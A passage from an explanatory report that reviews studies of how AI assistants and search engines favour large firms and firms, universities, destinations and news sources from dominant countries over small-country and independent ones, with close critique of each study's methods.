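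When Parikh pressed the models for a favourite, some picked a brand from a different country, switching from Tesla to the Korean firm Hyundai, or from Samsung, also Korean, to Google's Pixel. The brand that a model gave when asked simply to name one was its final pick only 31% of the time, but it was still in the model's list of recommendations 83% of the time. A famous brand therefore usually takes one of the places in the consideration set, where a rival from a small country would need to appear. Since Parikh scored only one brand per question, the results can't show what share of a whole list goes to American firms.

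*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) compared 2026 models' recommendations with firm size, which ChoiceEval did only loosely. The study covered 50 firms in five industries and ran 250 questions five times each on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, in February and again in September. Bigger firms tended to get more mentions, and the rank correlation between size and mentions within industries was 0.64.

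But mentions were spread much more evenly than revenue. Among the business software firms, the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, was 0.19 for mentions and 0.81 for annual revenue. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one party has nearly everything. The smaller firms in the sample therefore got a larger share of mentions than of sales. This is partly because Amazon can appear only once in an answer, however much it sells.

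Among the e-commerce firms, Lithuania's Vinted was seventh by size but fifth by mentions, and Canada's Shopify was fourth by size but second by mentions. Sweden's H&M and Germany's Zalando were second and third by size, but neither made the top five for mentions. The questions may explain this better than nationality does, since Shopify is an obvious answer for anyone who wants to open an online shop, and H&M isn't. Żatuchin didn't test the effect of a firm's country, and deliberately included some Nordic and Baltic challengers. The flatter distribution therefore covers firms that are already fairly visible, and a small shoemaker might still get no mentions.

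One result on recent models suggests that the developer's country matters more than ChoiceEval indicates. In *Cultural Encoding in Large Language Models*, Huang, Situ and Ye (2026) collected 1,909 answers to English questions about 30 brands. Three Chinese assistants mentioned the brand in 88.9% of their answers, against 58.3% for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. This is weak evidence because the researchers work for a Chinese AI consultancy and their main case study is a product that shares the consultancy's name. The Chinese assistants mentioned that product in 65.6% of the relevant answers, and the others never did.

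All of these tests use repeated questions because single answers vary. In Żatuchin's August study, ChatGPT's top recommendation changed across six identical runs for four of the six products tested. Averages are much steadier. When Rienecker and colleagues ran their laptop questions five times, the brand rankings had correlations of at least 0.95 with one another. A shoemaker who asks an assistant once and doesn't see its own name has therefore learned very little about how often the assistant recommends it.

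### University advice

Students who ask for advice often say where they come from, so part of the objection to ChoiceEval does not apply to them. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) invented 360 students by combining 40 nationalities, three genders and three financial backgrounds. Each student asked for three universities, with programmes, where they had a good chance of admission to a master's degree. The researchers sent every request ten times to each of three small open models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B.

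Between 52% and 80% of the suggestions, depending on the model, were in the United States or the United Kingdom. Those two countries have about 19% of the 1,503 universities in the 2024 QS ranking, which the researchers used as their catalogue, so their share of suggestions was roughly three to four times their share of ranked universities. This comparison counts every ranked university equally, and giving more weight to the top of the ranking would narrow the gap. But these students had asked where they were likely to get in, which is a reason to consider lower-ranked universities.

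The models also left out many countries. Llama suggested universities in about 60 countries (48% of the total), Mistral in 27 and Gemma in 22 (17%). Of the 46 Indian universities in the ranking, Llama named one and Gemma and Mistral named none, even though some of the invented students were Indian.

This lean was toward the United Kingdom at least as much as the United States. Given only a student's nationality, Llama most often recommended universities in the United Kingdom, and its most common suggestion, even for Americans, was the University of Edinburgh. Gemma also recommended mainly British universities to Chinese, Nigerian, Indian and Cuban students. Both models have American developers, so this fits the earlier evidence that training text matters more than the developer's country.

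A student who mentions a nationality may still want to study abroad, and the request didn't say whether they did. The three models are also much smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT or Gemini, and Shailya and colleagues warn that larger ones may behave differently. The comparison between models is rough too, because the researchers recorded nearly twice as many suggestions from Llama as from Gemma, which gave Llama more chances to include another country.

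### Travel advice

An assistant can disadvantage a place by not suggesting it, or by having little to say when a traveller asks about it. Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi (2024), in *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, measured the second problem. They put about 100,000 travel requests about cities, towns and villages in 190 countries to five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. They scored how distinctive each answer was by how rare its words were in the answers about other places. A mention of dosa, for example, would raise the score of an answer about a place in India.

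Answers about sub-Saharan Africa were 37% to 43% less distinctive than answers about North America, depending on the model. Scores for distinctiveness were highest for India, Italy, Japan and the United States, so wealth alone doesn't explain the pattern. The scores correlated more strongly with how often a large collection of training text mentioned a country (0.45 to 0.53) than with the country's income per person (0.27 to 0.39). Distinctive advice can still be wrong, and the researchers didn't find a workable way to check its accuracy. But a guesthouse in a town that is rarely written about gains little from a traveller's question if the answer would fit any town in the region.

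Andreev, Kosmas and colleagues (2025), in *Destination (Un)Known*, studied which destinations assistants suggest in the first place, and their results are quite different from ChoiceEval's. They used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which ChoiceEval also tested, and simulated 216 travellers from eight countries who varied in age, gender and interests. Each traveller stated a home country, connected through that country and asked for five destinations, then made two follow-up requests. The design allowed for 6,480 suggestions.

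Both models suggested Japan far more often than any other country, GPT-4o to 89% of travellers and DeepSeek to 77%. Portugal came second with both. GPT-4o suggested the United States to only 13% of travellers, although the country appeared in 49% of its answers about travel destinations in ChoiceEval. DeepSeek's figure for the United States is 14%, but this may be a misprint. The published table lists only 30 suggestions for the United States, yet ranks it seventh, between countries that DeepSeek suggested more than 50 times.

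The most obvious difference between the two audits is that only one stated a home country in its prompts, though the questions also differed in wording, and "I am from Germany" may suggest a trip abroad. The American lean in ChoiceEval's travel answers therefore seems to depend on the prompt. The United States scores highly on the World Economic Forum's index of travel and tourism, and by that standard the assistants Andreev and colleagues tested suggested it too rarely. For both models, a country's score on the index correlated only weakly with how often it was suggested, and the correlation could be due to chance.

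Both assistants recommended several small countries often. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each suggested New Zealand to 30% of travellers, while GPT-4o suggested Iceland to 19% and DeepSeek to 30%. Iceland has a lot of English-language travel writing for its size, which may help, but the audit didn't look at causes.

The researchers also report a domestic share of 22.8% for GPT-4o and 34.6% for DeepSeek. These percentages seem to count travellers who got at least one domestic suggestion, because each country had 27 travellers and every published national figure is a multiple of one in 27. The share of all suggestions that were domestic would then be lower. Results varied widely by country. GPT-4o suggested a domestic trip to 93% of Indian travellers, 4% of Americans and no Britons or Saudis, while DeepSeek did so for 59% of Americans. None of the eight home countries is small, so the audit can't show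 how often a traveller from Sweden or Estonia would get a domestic suggestion.

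## Does the bias go away when the user's country or language is given?

An assistant usually recommends more local firms when the user names a country or asks in that country's language. The size of the increase depends on the product, on whether the assistant is given the country or the language, and on how much information it has about the country's firms. Giving the country or language does little to help a small-country producer whose buyers are abroad.

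### What naming a country changed

Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024) ran an early test of this in *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, asking GPT-4o and three small open models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) about shoes, clothing, drinks and electronics. They collected global and local brands from 15 countries and counted a brand as local if it had no showroom abroad.

Their first experiment used fill-in questions in two directions. In one, the model completed a sentence about a brand, such as "Nike (a global brand)", with a good, bad or neutral word, such as "fashionable", "unfashionable" or "alright". In the other, it was given the word and chose between a global brand, a local brand and an unnamed "glocal" one, which sells worldwide but adapts to each market. The researchers measured how strongly the model associated global brands with good words and local brands with bad ones, on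 a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no association.

All four models made that association in both directions, but its strength ranged from 0.037 for Gemma to 0.490 for Mistral. GPT-4o scored 0.185 when choosing words and 0.423 when choosing brands. Its scores also varied by product, at 0.358 and 0.679 for electronics but only 0.062 and 0.054 for drinks. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since most countries have a decent local soft drink but few have a local rival to Apple.

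Much of the effect came from the phrase "local brand" itself. Some questions used only "global brand" or "local brand" instead of brand names, to check that the models weren't simply marking down unfamiliar names. The association was usually stronger without the names. For GPT-4o choosing words, it was 0.394 without names and 0.143 with them. So the models were marking down a label that a Swedish runner would hardly ever type. Even the questions with real names added the label in brackets, so the experiment can't show how the models would rate a small brand by its name alone.

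The second experiment asked models to choose a luxury or non-luxury brand as a gift for each of two friends, one in a high-income country and one in a low-income country. The prompt said they could choose the same kind for both. GPT-4o chose luxury for the friend in the richer country 98.9% of the time and for the friend in the poorer country 2.0% of the time. Gemma had the highest luxury rate for the friend in the poorer country, at 16.1%. Asking about both friends together encourages different answers. The test also concerns where consumers live, so it doesn't directly measure effects on producers. The results do show that models use a country's name to guess what a person wants, and that the guess can be a crude stereotype about income.

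In the third experiment, the user named a home country, said that a global and a local brand cost the same, and asked which to buy. The experiment covered all 193 members of the United Nations and all four product types. GPT-4o chose the local brand 75% of the time, Mistral 76% and Llama 85%, but Gemma only 23%.

The models that linked "local brand" with unflattering words mostly recommended local brands when the user named a country. Kamruzzaman and colleagues interpret this as a country-of-origin effect, in which the home country's name makes its brands more attractive. But they didn't ask the same question without a country, so the size of the shift is unknown. The fill-in questions are a poor substitute because the task is different.

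The third experiment also set an easier task than real shopping advice. The model only had to pick the word "local", while a Swede who asks for running shoes needs the name of a Swedish shoemaker. A model that picks "local" may still be unable to name one.

### Location and language are separate signals

An assistant can learn a user's country from a statement in the question, the internet connection or the language. Kamruzzaman and colleagues varied only the stated country and kept everything in English. Żatuchin's test of ChatGPT varied the connection and the language. Changing the language did much more than changing the connection to bring up domestic accounting software, but neither helped bring up domestic project management software.

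*The Language Blind Spot* suggests the same. *Lost In Translation* (Moaiandin, 2026), a trade column for search marketers, also reports that an assistant recommends different brands when it answers the same buying questions in five languages.

A plausible reason for the difference is that a connection from Tallinn reveals where the user is but adds no Estonian names to what the model learned in training, whereas a question in Estonian makes the model draw on Estonian text. If the assistant then searches in Estonian, it will find pages that discuss Estonian firms, so the benefit depends on what other people have written in the language. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025), which compares AI search with Google across languages and product areas, found that AI search strongly favours third-party coverage over a brand's own pages. A shoemaker with a good Swedish website but no Swedish reviews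 might therefore gain little when a Swede asks in Swedish.

A localised answer may also favour firms that are already popular in the country. Researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada put more than 7,500 questions about subjects such as cars, recipes, home heating and climate policy to AI models, with each question going to at least six of 11 models. According to the university's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), the models tended to favour the status quo. Asked whether to go ahead with a plan, they agreed 70% of the time if it was already in place and 34% of the time if it was new. The models did take regional patterns into account, but the researchers found a bias toward the status quo there too. The study was about choices that affect the climate, so applying it to brands is an inference. If it does apply, an assistant told that the user lives in Sweden will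 recommend what most Swedes already buy, which could more easily be Nike or a large Swedish chain than a small shoemaker.

### When missing news makes a foreign firm look better

A model with little information about a country's firms can also overrate them. Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's R1 on 4,978 firms listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Each model forecast every firm's share price and earnings per share on December 31, 2024, and wrote a short description of its business. Both models' training data ended around the middle of 2024, so it did not include the actual year-end figures.

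GPT-4.1's price forecasts were on average 2.4 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, or 12.5% of the average actual price. Its earnings forecasts were 0.4 yuan a share higher, or 68% of average actual earnings, and its descriptions were more positive. Its errors were also larger than DeepSeek's, by 12.3% for prices and 67.8% for earnings. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for firms' size, profitability, debt and past returns. They call this optimism "foreign bias" because it is the reverse of human investors' tendency to favour their own country's shares.

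To look for the cause, the researchers then counted each firm's coverage in American and Chinese media and found that many firms had little or no American coverage. GPT-4.1 was most optimistic, relative to DeepSeek, about firms whose bad news had appeared mainly in China, and more pessimistic than DeepSeek about firms whose good news had appeared mainly there. The gap between the models was roughly 30% smaller for prices and 55% smaller for earnings among Chinese firms that are also listed in the United States. Those firms file reports in English and get more attention from the American financial press.

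In the most direct test, the researchers gave both models the missing news, as summaries of all the Chinese-language news about each firm from June 2022 to June 2024. The gap between the models then became statistically indistinguishable from zero for prices, earnings and the tone of the descriptions. DeepSeek's answers hardly changed, while GPT-4.1's became less optimistic. Giving the models five randomly chosen full articles about each firm had much the same effect.

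Two further tests count against the idea that OpenAI had tuned its model to be polite about China. The models' forecasts didn't differ for invented firms with Chinese-sounding names and differed little for real American firms.

The gap also persisted when the researchers varied the prompt language, the use of retrieval, the model version and the forecast length. Asking in the local language helped a lot in the accounting-software test, but there the model had to come up with names, and the local language can help it recall more of them. A forecast question already names the firm, and changing the language doesn't supply news the model lacks. It is less clear why retrieval didn't help when supplying the news did. The model's searches may have missed the Chinese coverage.

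A model trained on little text about a firm is unlikely to suggest it, but can describe it too favourably when a user asks about it by name. The description depends on which news coverage was in the training data. Suppose Chinese media ran 30 stories about a firm, 20 of them unfavourable, and American media ran five, only one of them unfavourable. A model trained mainly on American text would probably describe the firm as a success, while one trained mainly on Chinese text would probably describe it as in trouble. If the stories missing from the American model's data had been mostly favourable, its description would have been too negative instead. Cao and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict the direction of the error, because developers don't disclose what their training data leaves out.

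They also argue that the Chinese news was missing from GPT-4.1's training data altogether. They reason that if the model had learned the news weakly, the supplied summaries would have competed with what it had already learned and closed only part of the gap. The experiment shows that supplying local news worked, whether or not the model had seen it in training. The argument is less convincing, because models often follow the prompt over what they learned in training, as most did in Chu and Hou's skincare comparisons when an unknown product had better specifications.

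The same kind of error might be harder to spot for a small country. China has an enormous press and a leading model, DeepSeek, to compare with GPT-4.1. Few small countries have a leading model, so an investor who asks an American assistant about a Swedish or Estonian firm may have no second opinion that draws on local news. Overly positive answers would help a weak firm raise money more cheaply than it should, while a good firm whose successes only the local press had reported would lose out.

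Some evidence suggests the bias could spread to people. After ChatGPT's release, American analysts became modestly more optimistic about Chinese firms than analysts in China were, mainly for the firms with the biggest gaps in coverage. As with GPT-4.1, the shift reversed where the missing news was good. Cao and colleagues warn that their design can't show that AI caused the change.

### Independent shops and domestic shops

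Questions about where to shop nearby are the easiest to localise, because the answer has to be in the user's area. Several reports from 2026 found that assistants still favour large firms in these answers. Most of the figures come from companies, and they concern the size of a business, not its nationality.

The largest set is from Vaer AI, which analysed 460,000 shopping answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI products in partnership with Lightspeed Commerce, a Canadian firm that sells software to shops. Dasilva (2026) wrote up the results for Fortune in *Lightspeed Commerce CEO*. He founded Lightspeed, so he has an interest in them. Large and small retailers each supplied about 38% of the sources that the assistants cited, but big chains got 52% of the top recommendations and smaller businesses got 20%. In one example, half of ChatGPT's six sources for a New York shopper who wanted office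 supplies were small neighbourhood shops, but it put Staples first.

The bias starts before the assistant reads any sources. When ChatGPT put retailers' names into its own web searches, 97% of those retailers were large or mid-sized chains. The gap also widened as shoppers got closer to buying. Small retailers' share of top recommendations fell from about 30% for general browsing to 10% for specific branded products, while large retailers' share rose from about 40% to 60%.

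Adding the word "independent" to the question more than doubled the share of small and local retailers among the recommendations. It also cut the big national chains' share of retailer sources from around 44% to as low as 9%. The assistants could evidently find the small shops when asked. Dasilva objects that shoppers shouldn't need to know the right word. The same objection applies to countries, since a Swede who doesn't think to ask for Swedish shoes gets the default list.

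Four days after that article, MobileSyrup's *ChatGPT regularly ignores small Canadian businesses in searches* (2026) reported that AI answers about where to shop, eat or find a specialist service mention independent businesses less than half the time. This study is probably separate from Lightspeed's, although Lightspeed is also Canadian. It covers restaurants and services as well as shops, and it measures whether independents are mentioned, whereas Lightspeed's main figures measure who comes first. Because the two reports measure different things and may share a source, their figures can't be added together or treated as confirming each other.

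"Less than half" could mean that fewer than half of the answers mention any independent business, or that assistants name fewer than half of the independent businesses. Zarla (2026), which builds websites for small businesses, measured the second in ten American cities and found that ChatGPT or Google's AI named 43.65% of 1,851 local firms. Zarla picked the firms from the top 20 Google results for each trade and city, so a random sample of small businesses would probably be named less often.

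Other company data is more encouraging for small sellers. Recomaze's *State of AI Commerce 2026* (2026) ran six tests on each of 9,720 online stores and found that the AI didn't recommend 60% of them for any of their products. But the recommendations were spread over 50,287 brands, and the most recommended, Etsy, got only 1.3%. According to The Next Web's *AI is choosing which online stores you see*, the type of product was the best predictor of whether a store appeared. About 52% of food and drink stores never appeared, compared with 67% of clothing stores and 74% of home goods stores, perhaps because a system that works with text can't easily judge how a product looks.

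Recomaze's results don't necessarily contradict Lightspeed's. Hundreds of chains could together take half of the top places without any one of them taking more than 1%. The tests also differ. Recomaze tested only Google's Gemini and scanned each store once, using software-written questions. Assistants' answers vary between runs, so a single scan is a rough guide to any one store.

These studies measure the share of independent businesses, which can change without any change in the domestic share. Suppose someone in Toronto asks where to buy running shoes, and the assistant names the Canadian chains Running Room and Sport Chek, along with Nike, Adidas and Foot Locker. The domestic share is 40% and the independent share is zero. If the assistant replaced both Canadian chains with independent Toronto shops, the independent share would rise to 40% and the domestic share would stay the same. If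 those shops stocked only American shoes, a Canadian shoemaker would gain nothing. In Lightspeed's New York example, every independent shop the assistant left out was in the dominant market, so the example is evidence of a bias toward size, but not for or against home-market bias.

### Buyers who never mention the small country

Giving the user's country or language helps most when people ask from their own country. A Swede who asks in Swedish or says where they live is more likely to hear about Swedish firms, if the assistant has enough information about them. For products such as accounting software, the improvement can be large.

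Giving the user's country or language does little for exports. A German runner has no reason to mention Sweden or write in Swedish, which would help a Swedish shoemaker. Mentioning Germany or writing in German helps the shoemaker's German competitors. In Kamruzzaman and colleagues' country test, three of the four models favoured the "local" brand, which for a German buyer would be a German one. A Swedish brand is local in only one of the 193 countries tested.

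An assistant can still suggest a small country unprompted if the country is already known worldwide for what the buyer wants. The assistants in Andreev and colleagues' study often recommended Iceland and New Zealand to foreign travellers, and a buyer who asks for a luxury watch will probably hear about Swiss brands without naming Switzerland. Most producers in small countries have no such reputation.

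The shoemaker described earlier sells 18,000 pairs at home and 12,000 abroad, and losing a tenth of all sales cut its profit by 60%. If localisation protected every sale in Sweden, losing a tenth of exports would still cost it €48,000, or 24% of its profit. The loss could be larger if assistants abroad became better at recommending their own users' local brands.

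## Whose websites and news media do search engines and assistants show?

When an assistant searches the web, it selects websites as well as products, and a newspaper or health site that it leaves out loses potential readers. In 2026, 10% of people across 48 countries got news from AI chatbots, up from 7% the year before (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026, *Web search in Latin America*). If the search engine behind an assistant already favours websites from a few countries, the assistant starts from those results.

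### How local was ordinary search?

Early search engines covered American websites far better than others. Vaughan and Thelwall (2004), in *Search Engine Coverage Bias*, checked whether three search engines had indexed 521 commercial sites from the United States, China, Taiwan and Singapore. Google had indexed 87% of the American sites, 75% of the Taiwanese, 70% of the Chinese and 56% of the Singaporean ones. The gap was much wider for individual pages. Across the three engines, the median American site had 89% of its pages indexed, the median Chinese site 22% and the median Taiwanese site 3%. Over half of the Singaporean sites had no pages indexed.

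All the Singaporean sites were in English, so language doesn't explain this. Links explain more of it. Search engines discover sites by following links from sites they already know, and sites tend to link to others in their own country, so an engine that has indexed most American sites finds new American ones quickly. When Vaughan and Thelwall divided each site's coverage by the number of links to it, the American lead disappeared. The adjustment is crude, since a tenth link probably helps less than a first, but it supports their conclusion that the lead could arise without the engines being designed to favour American sites.

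A search engine could still cover a small country's sites well. Vaughan and Thelwall cite a 1999 test in which AltaVista covered 82% of the Finnish sites sampled and 36% of the Egyptian ones.

A site can be indexed and still not appear on the first page of results. For *Digital Hegemonies*, Ballatore, Graham and Sen (2017) searched Google's national versions for the names of 188 capital cities. For 61 countries, more than half of the first-page content came from the United States, according to Graham's (2017) summary. In Africa, only eight countries had mostly local results. A search for "Accra" on Google's Ghanaian page returned pages from six countries, five of them in the Global North.

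The strength of a country's scientific publishing best predicted local results, and wealth and internet access alone weren't enough. Graham suggests that countries that produce good research also tend to produce web pages that rank well. He adds that Google has long favoured pages with many links, which makes it hard for little-known sites to become better known. City names are a narrow test, though, and a search for a local plumber or last night's football score would probably return more local pages.

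Google News, which has a separate edition for each country, shows a much higher share of domestic outlets. *Origin and Weight of News Media Outlets Indexed on Google News* (Cobos, 2021) examined 3.7 million stories from the Brazilian, Mexican and Colombian editions in early 2015. Kerche and colleagues, citing that study, put the domestic share of the main pages at 88.9% for Brazil, 78.3% for Mexico and 63% for Colombia. Large, long-established outlets appeared most often in all three countries.

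A later count suggests that little has changed. Cordeiro, Lopezosa and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Google News coverage*, recorded the front pages of five national editions every day in January 2024 and found that the most frequent source in each was a national outlet. In Portugal, the smallest of the five countries, the top three sources were all Portuguese (Público, RTP Notícias and Expresso) and together supplied 27% of the headlines. In Colombia, the top three supplied 38%. A service built around national editions can therefore show mostly domestic news, though much of the benefit goes to a few big outlets.

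### Latin American news in search engines and assistants

Kerche and colleagues tested whether people see less domestic news when they ask an assistant instead of a search engine. They used a database of worldwide news coverage to find events from April 29 to May 29, 2025 in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, El Salvador, Haiti, Mexico, Peru and Venezuela. For each country they selected the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned events, leaving out any with fewer than five mentions. One researcher then removed events that had no proper connection to the country, which left 1,901.

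GPT-4o mini turned each headline into a question that someone might type, such as whether a threat could affect Lady Gaga's future concerts in Brazil. It also translated the questions into Portuguese for Brazil, French for Haiti and Spanish for the rest. The researchers sent them to Google, Bing and Yahoo, and to four models that can search the web: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 and Perplexity's Sonar. With 49,207 requests, they covered four kinds of user:

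- A local asks in the local language from the country where the event happened.
- A tourist asks in English from that country.
- A diaspora user asks in the local language from the United States.
- A foreigner asks in English from the United States.

The researchers kept only news outlets, assigned each one to a country and calculated two measures. One, the domestic share, is the proportion of outlets in an answer that come from the country where the event happened, averaged over all answers. Suppose one answer about an event in Peru lists the Peruvian newspaper El Comercio and the BBC, and another lists El Comercio, La República (also Peruvian) and Reuters. The proportions are 50% and 67%, so the domestic share is 58%.

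The effective number of outlets measures how often different answers rely on the same outlets. If you pick one outlet at random from each of the two answers above, there are six possible pairs and only one matches (El Comercio with El Comercio), so the chance of a match is one in six. The researchers average this chance over all pairs of answers and divide 1 by the result. An average of one in six would give an effective number of 6, the same as for a system that drew its sources evenly from six outlets. A system that always cited the same Peruvian newspaper would have a domestic share of 100% but an effective number of 1, the lowest possible value.

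On average, 41.3% of the news that search engines returned to local users was domestic, and all four models returned a smaller share. The table gives the difference between each model and the search engine average, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

| Model | Local | Diaspora | Tourist | Foreigner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −3.6 | +1.5* | +5.9 | +3.4 |
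| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −9.2 | −4.1 | +1.0* | −0.4* |
| Grok 3 | −9.5 | +2.1 | −7.6 | −2.3 |
| Perplexity Sonar | −11.6 | −1.5 | −3.7 | +1.8 |

For local users, the domestic share of news is about 9% lower with GPT-4o mini and 28% lower with Perplexity than with the search engines. Google returned the smallest domestic share of the three engines, so someone switching from Google would see a smaller change. Compared with Google alone, GPT-4o mini's domestic share was not statistically significantly lower, but the other three models still showed less domestic news.

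GPT-4o mini gave tourists and foreigners more domestic news than the search engines did, while Grok gave them less, so there is no general pattern for these users. Local outlets therefore lose most clearly with readers in their own country who ask in their own language, who are probably most of their audience.

Language models also did not always use less diverse news than search engines, despite the paper's title. When foreigners asked in English about events in one country, the effective number of outlets was 80 to 87 for the search engines and 12 to 45 for the models. For local users, it was 54 for Bing, 45 for Yahoo and 24 for Google. Grok (42) and Claude (29) drew on a wider range than Google, while Perplexity (18) and GPT-4o mini (16) drew on a narrower range than any of the search engines.

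### Which countries had the most domestic news?

Only Brazil and Argentina had a domestic share above 50% across the search engines and models. The share generally rose with the number of web addresses registered under a country's own ending, such as .br for Brazil. This is plausible, since a country with more websites gives a search engine more domestic pages to find. But the comparison covers only nine countries, and those with more websites also tend to have more people and newsrooms, so the effect of websites alone is unclear.

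The share of domestic news sometimes varied more between search engines than between engines and assistants. In Peru, Google's share differed from the other engines' by more than 20 percentage points, about twice the largest average gap between a model and the engines. An assistant's share could therefore depend heavily on which engine supplies its results. GPT-4o mini showed more domestic news than Google in both Peru and El Salvador.

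### How much weight can the Latin American results bear?

Kerche and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, most of them small and cheap. Current assistants search more and may choose sources differently. The study also used APIs, which in Żatuchin's tests gave answers that were less local than those from ChatGPT itself. Claude's search was available in only five of the nine countries, so its averages cover fewer countries than the other models' averages.

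GPT-4o mini's figures aren't quite comparable with the rest, because the researchers had only the sources it cited. For the other models, they could see every page the search returned, cited or not. If GPT-4o mini cited its most familiar outlets and left out the others, its effective number would look too low. Its domestic share could look too high or too low.

Some of the questions were poor tests of domestic coverage. One published example, listed under Mexico, is about a Kentucky Derby event in the Quad Cities, in Iowa and Illinois. Few Mexican newspapers would cover that event. Another, listed under Brazil, is about when Hamas would release an American-Israeli hostage, and a Brazilian reader could reasonably want a foreign source for that. Such questions lower the 41.3% figure, but they affect the gap between assistants and search engines less, because every system got the same questions.

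The published results don't break foreign outlets down by country, so they are better evidence that domestic outlets lose places than that American ones gain them. A Mexican or Spanish newspaper, for example, counts as foreign in an answer about Colombia. American outlets did take most of the places in one case. Asked about a US Air Force veteran freed from detention in Venezuela, Grok listed five American outlets and one Indian outlet as its first six sources, though this is unsurprising because the man was American.

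### Copilot's news summaries in Australia

Australian outlets and their readers use English, so the outlets compete directly with American and British ones. Timothy Koskie, a researcher at the University of Sydney, collected 434 news summaries that Microsoft's Copilot assistant wrote for a user in Australia. About a fifth linked to any Australian media, according to the University of Sydney's *AI sidelines Australian journalism, new study finds* (2026). More than half of the most-cited websites were American. The Australian outlets that did appear were mostly a few dominant ones.

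The "fifth" includes every summary with at least one Australian link, even one with four foreign links. The domestic share of sources, as Kerche and colleagues measure it, was therefore at most about 20% and probably lower.

Koskie's prompts asked for global news, and Australia is a small part of the world, so a summary with no Australian link may be perfectly good. One of the seven prompts asked for the day's top global news stories, and three of the seven produced no Australian sources. The figures also have no baseline. It would be easier to say whether a fifth is low if Koskie had put the same prompts to a search engine, or to Copilot from Canada.

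But Copilot suggested these prompts, so they are a fair sample of what it encourages users to ask. Australian newspapers can also report on world events. Another of the prompts asked for the week's major health or medical news, without the word "global", and Australian outlets could certainly have answered that. Koskie's results are good evidence that Copilot's suggested prompts send Australians mostly to foreign media, but they don't show what Copilot would cite if someone asked about a Queensland election.

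Koskie recommends that developers factor the user's location into how these systems choose sources, and that Australia's planned bargaining scheme between platforms and publishers cover AI tools. The Copilot user already had an Australian location, so the location signal evidently had little effect without a rule for using it.

### Health answers by country and language

Australia did much better in a study of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's ordinary search results. For *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, Zha and Chang (2026) took the ten most-searched questions on each of 12 health topics, from diabetes to acupuncture, and searched Google for them with the location set to each of 11 countries. They searched in English in every country, and in a second language as well in four of them. They also put the questions to Baidu, China's largest search engine, in Chinese.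 The table shows the percentage of Google's citations that went to local sites.

| Country | English questions | Second-language questions |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 48.2 | not tested |
| United Kingdom | 41.3 | not tested |
| United States | 33.7 | not tested |
| Canada | 27.7 | not tested |
| Japan | 16.6 | 57.5 |
| Singapore | 11.5 | 40.2 |
| Norway | 8.5 | not tested |
| Malaysia | 4.6 | 42.1 |
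| South Korea | 2.7 | 36.4 |
| India | 2.3 | not tested |
| Nigeria | 0.2 | not tested |

Changing the language of the question raised the local share 3.5-fold in Japan and Singapore and 13.5-fold in South Korea, which matches the results for accounting software. The Norwegian figure is therefore a poor guide to what a typical Norwegian sees, since they would ask in Norwegian. It is relevant to immigrants and to anyone who searches in English out of habit. The result is more worrying for Nigeria and India, where English is an official language.

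Zha and Chang list only Chinese, Japanese and Korean as their non-English languages, so the second language for the Malaysian questions was apparently Chinese, although Malaysia's national language is Malay. If so, the 42.1% may not apply to most Malaysians.

Zha and Chang's method of identifying local sites probably understates some countries' shares. Outside the United States, they counted a site as local only if its address had the country's ending, such as .no or .in, so an Indian hospital with a .com address would not count. For the United States, they counted only government and university addresses and a few famous institutions, such as the Mayo Clinic, which left out commercial American health sites. The American share at home is therefore too low, and so is any estimate of how much American material other countries see.

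This method also misses local content on YouTube, so a Norwegian hospital's video there would not count as Norwegian. YouTube was the most-cited website in Google's American answers, ahead of the Mayo Clinic and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and it was also first in many other countries. Since Google's parent company owns YouTube, these citations also keep readers on its own service. Several of Baidu's most-cited sites were also its own, including its encyclopedia. For independent websites, competition from the intermediary's own sites may matter as much as the country they are in.

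### Similar answers from different websites

Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, found that changing the language of a question can replace nearly all the sources without changing the answer much. They translated 500 English questions that people had typed into Bing into Chinese, then submitted both versions to Google and Baidu from Milan in June and July 2026. Google's Chinese and English answers drew on 5,341 websites in total, of which 179 (3.4%) appeared in both languages. Baidu's Chinese answers and Google's English answers drew on 3,095 websites in total, of which 25 (0.8%) appeared in both sets.

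The answers themselves were much closer in meaning. On a scale where 1 means the same, the median similarity between matching answers ranged from 0.70 to 0.81, depending on which two settings the researchers compared. A reader may therefore learn roughly the same thing either way and have no reason to notice that it came from different websites, but the difference matters to the websites' owners.

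The overlap figures make the difference look somewhat larger than it is. Li and colleagues treated the Chinese and English editions of Wikipedia as separate websites, and they gave a site cited once the same weight as one cited a hundred times. They also didn't sort the sites by country, so a low overlap doesn't mean the Chinese answers relied on Chinese firms.

Baidu's citations were far more concentrated than those in Google's Chinese answers. The most-cited site received 27.1% of Baidu's citations, against 6.6% of Google's. The Gini coefficient was 0.90 for Baidu and 0.50 for Google, compared with 0.19 for software firms' mentions in Żatuchin's study. A Chinese-made system that cites Chinese websites could still leave most of them with almost no visibility.

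### Domestic citations outside news and health

The broadest recent count is *Local vs Global AI Citations* (Solis, 2026), by a consultant who advises firms on appearing in search and AI answers and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Solis put the same questions on ten topics, adapted to each country, to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Mode. Sites with the country's own domain ending, such as .br, received 41.4% of the citations in Brazil, 38.3% in the United Kingdom and 24.0% in Spain.

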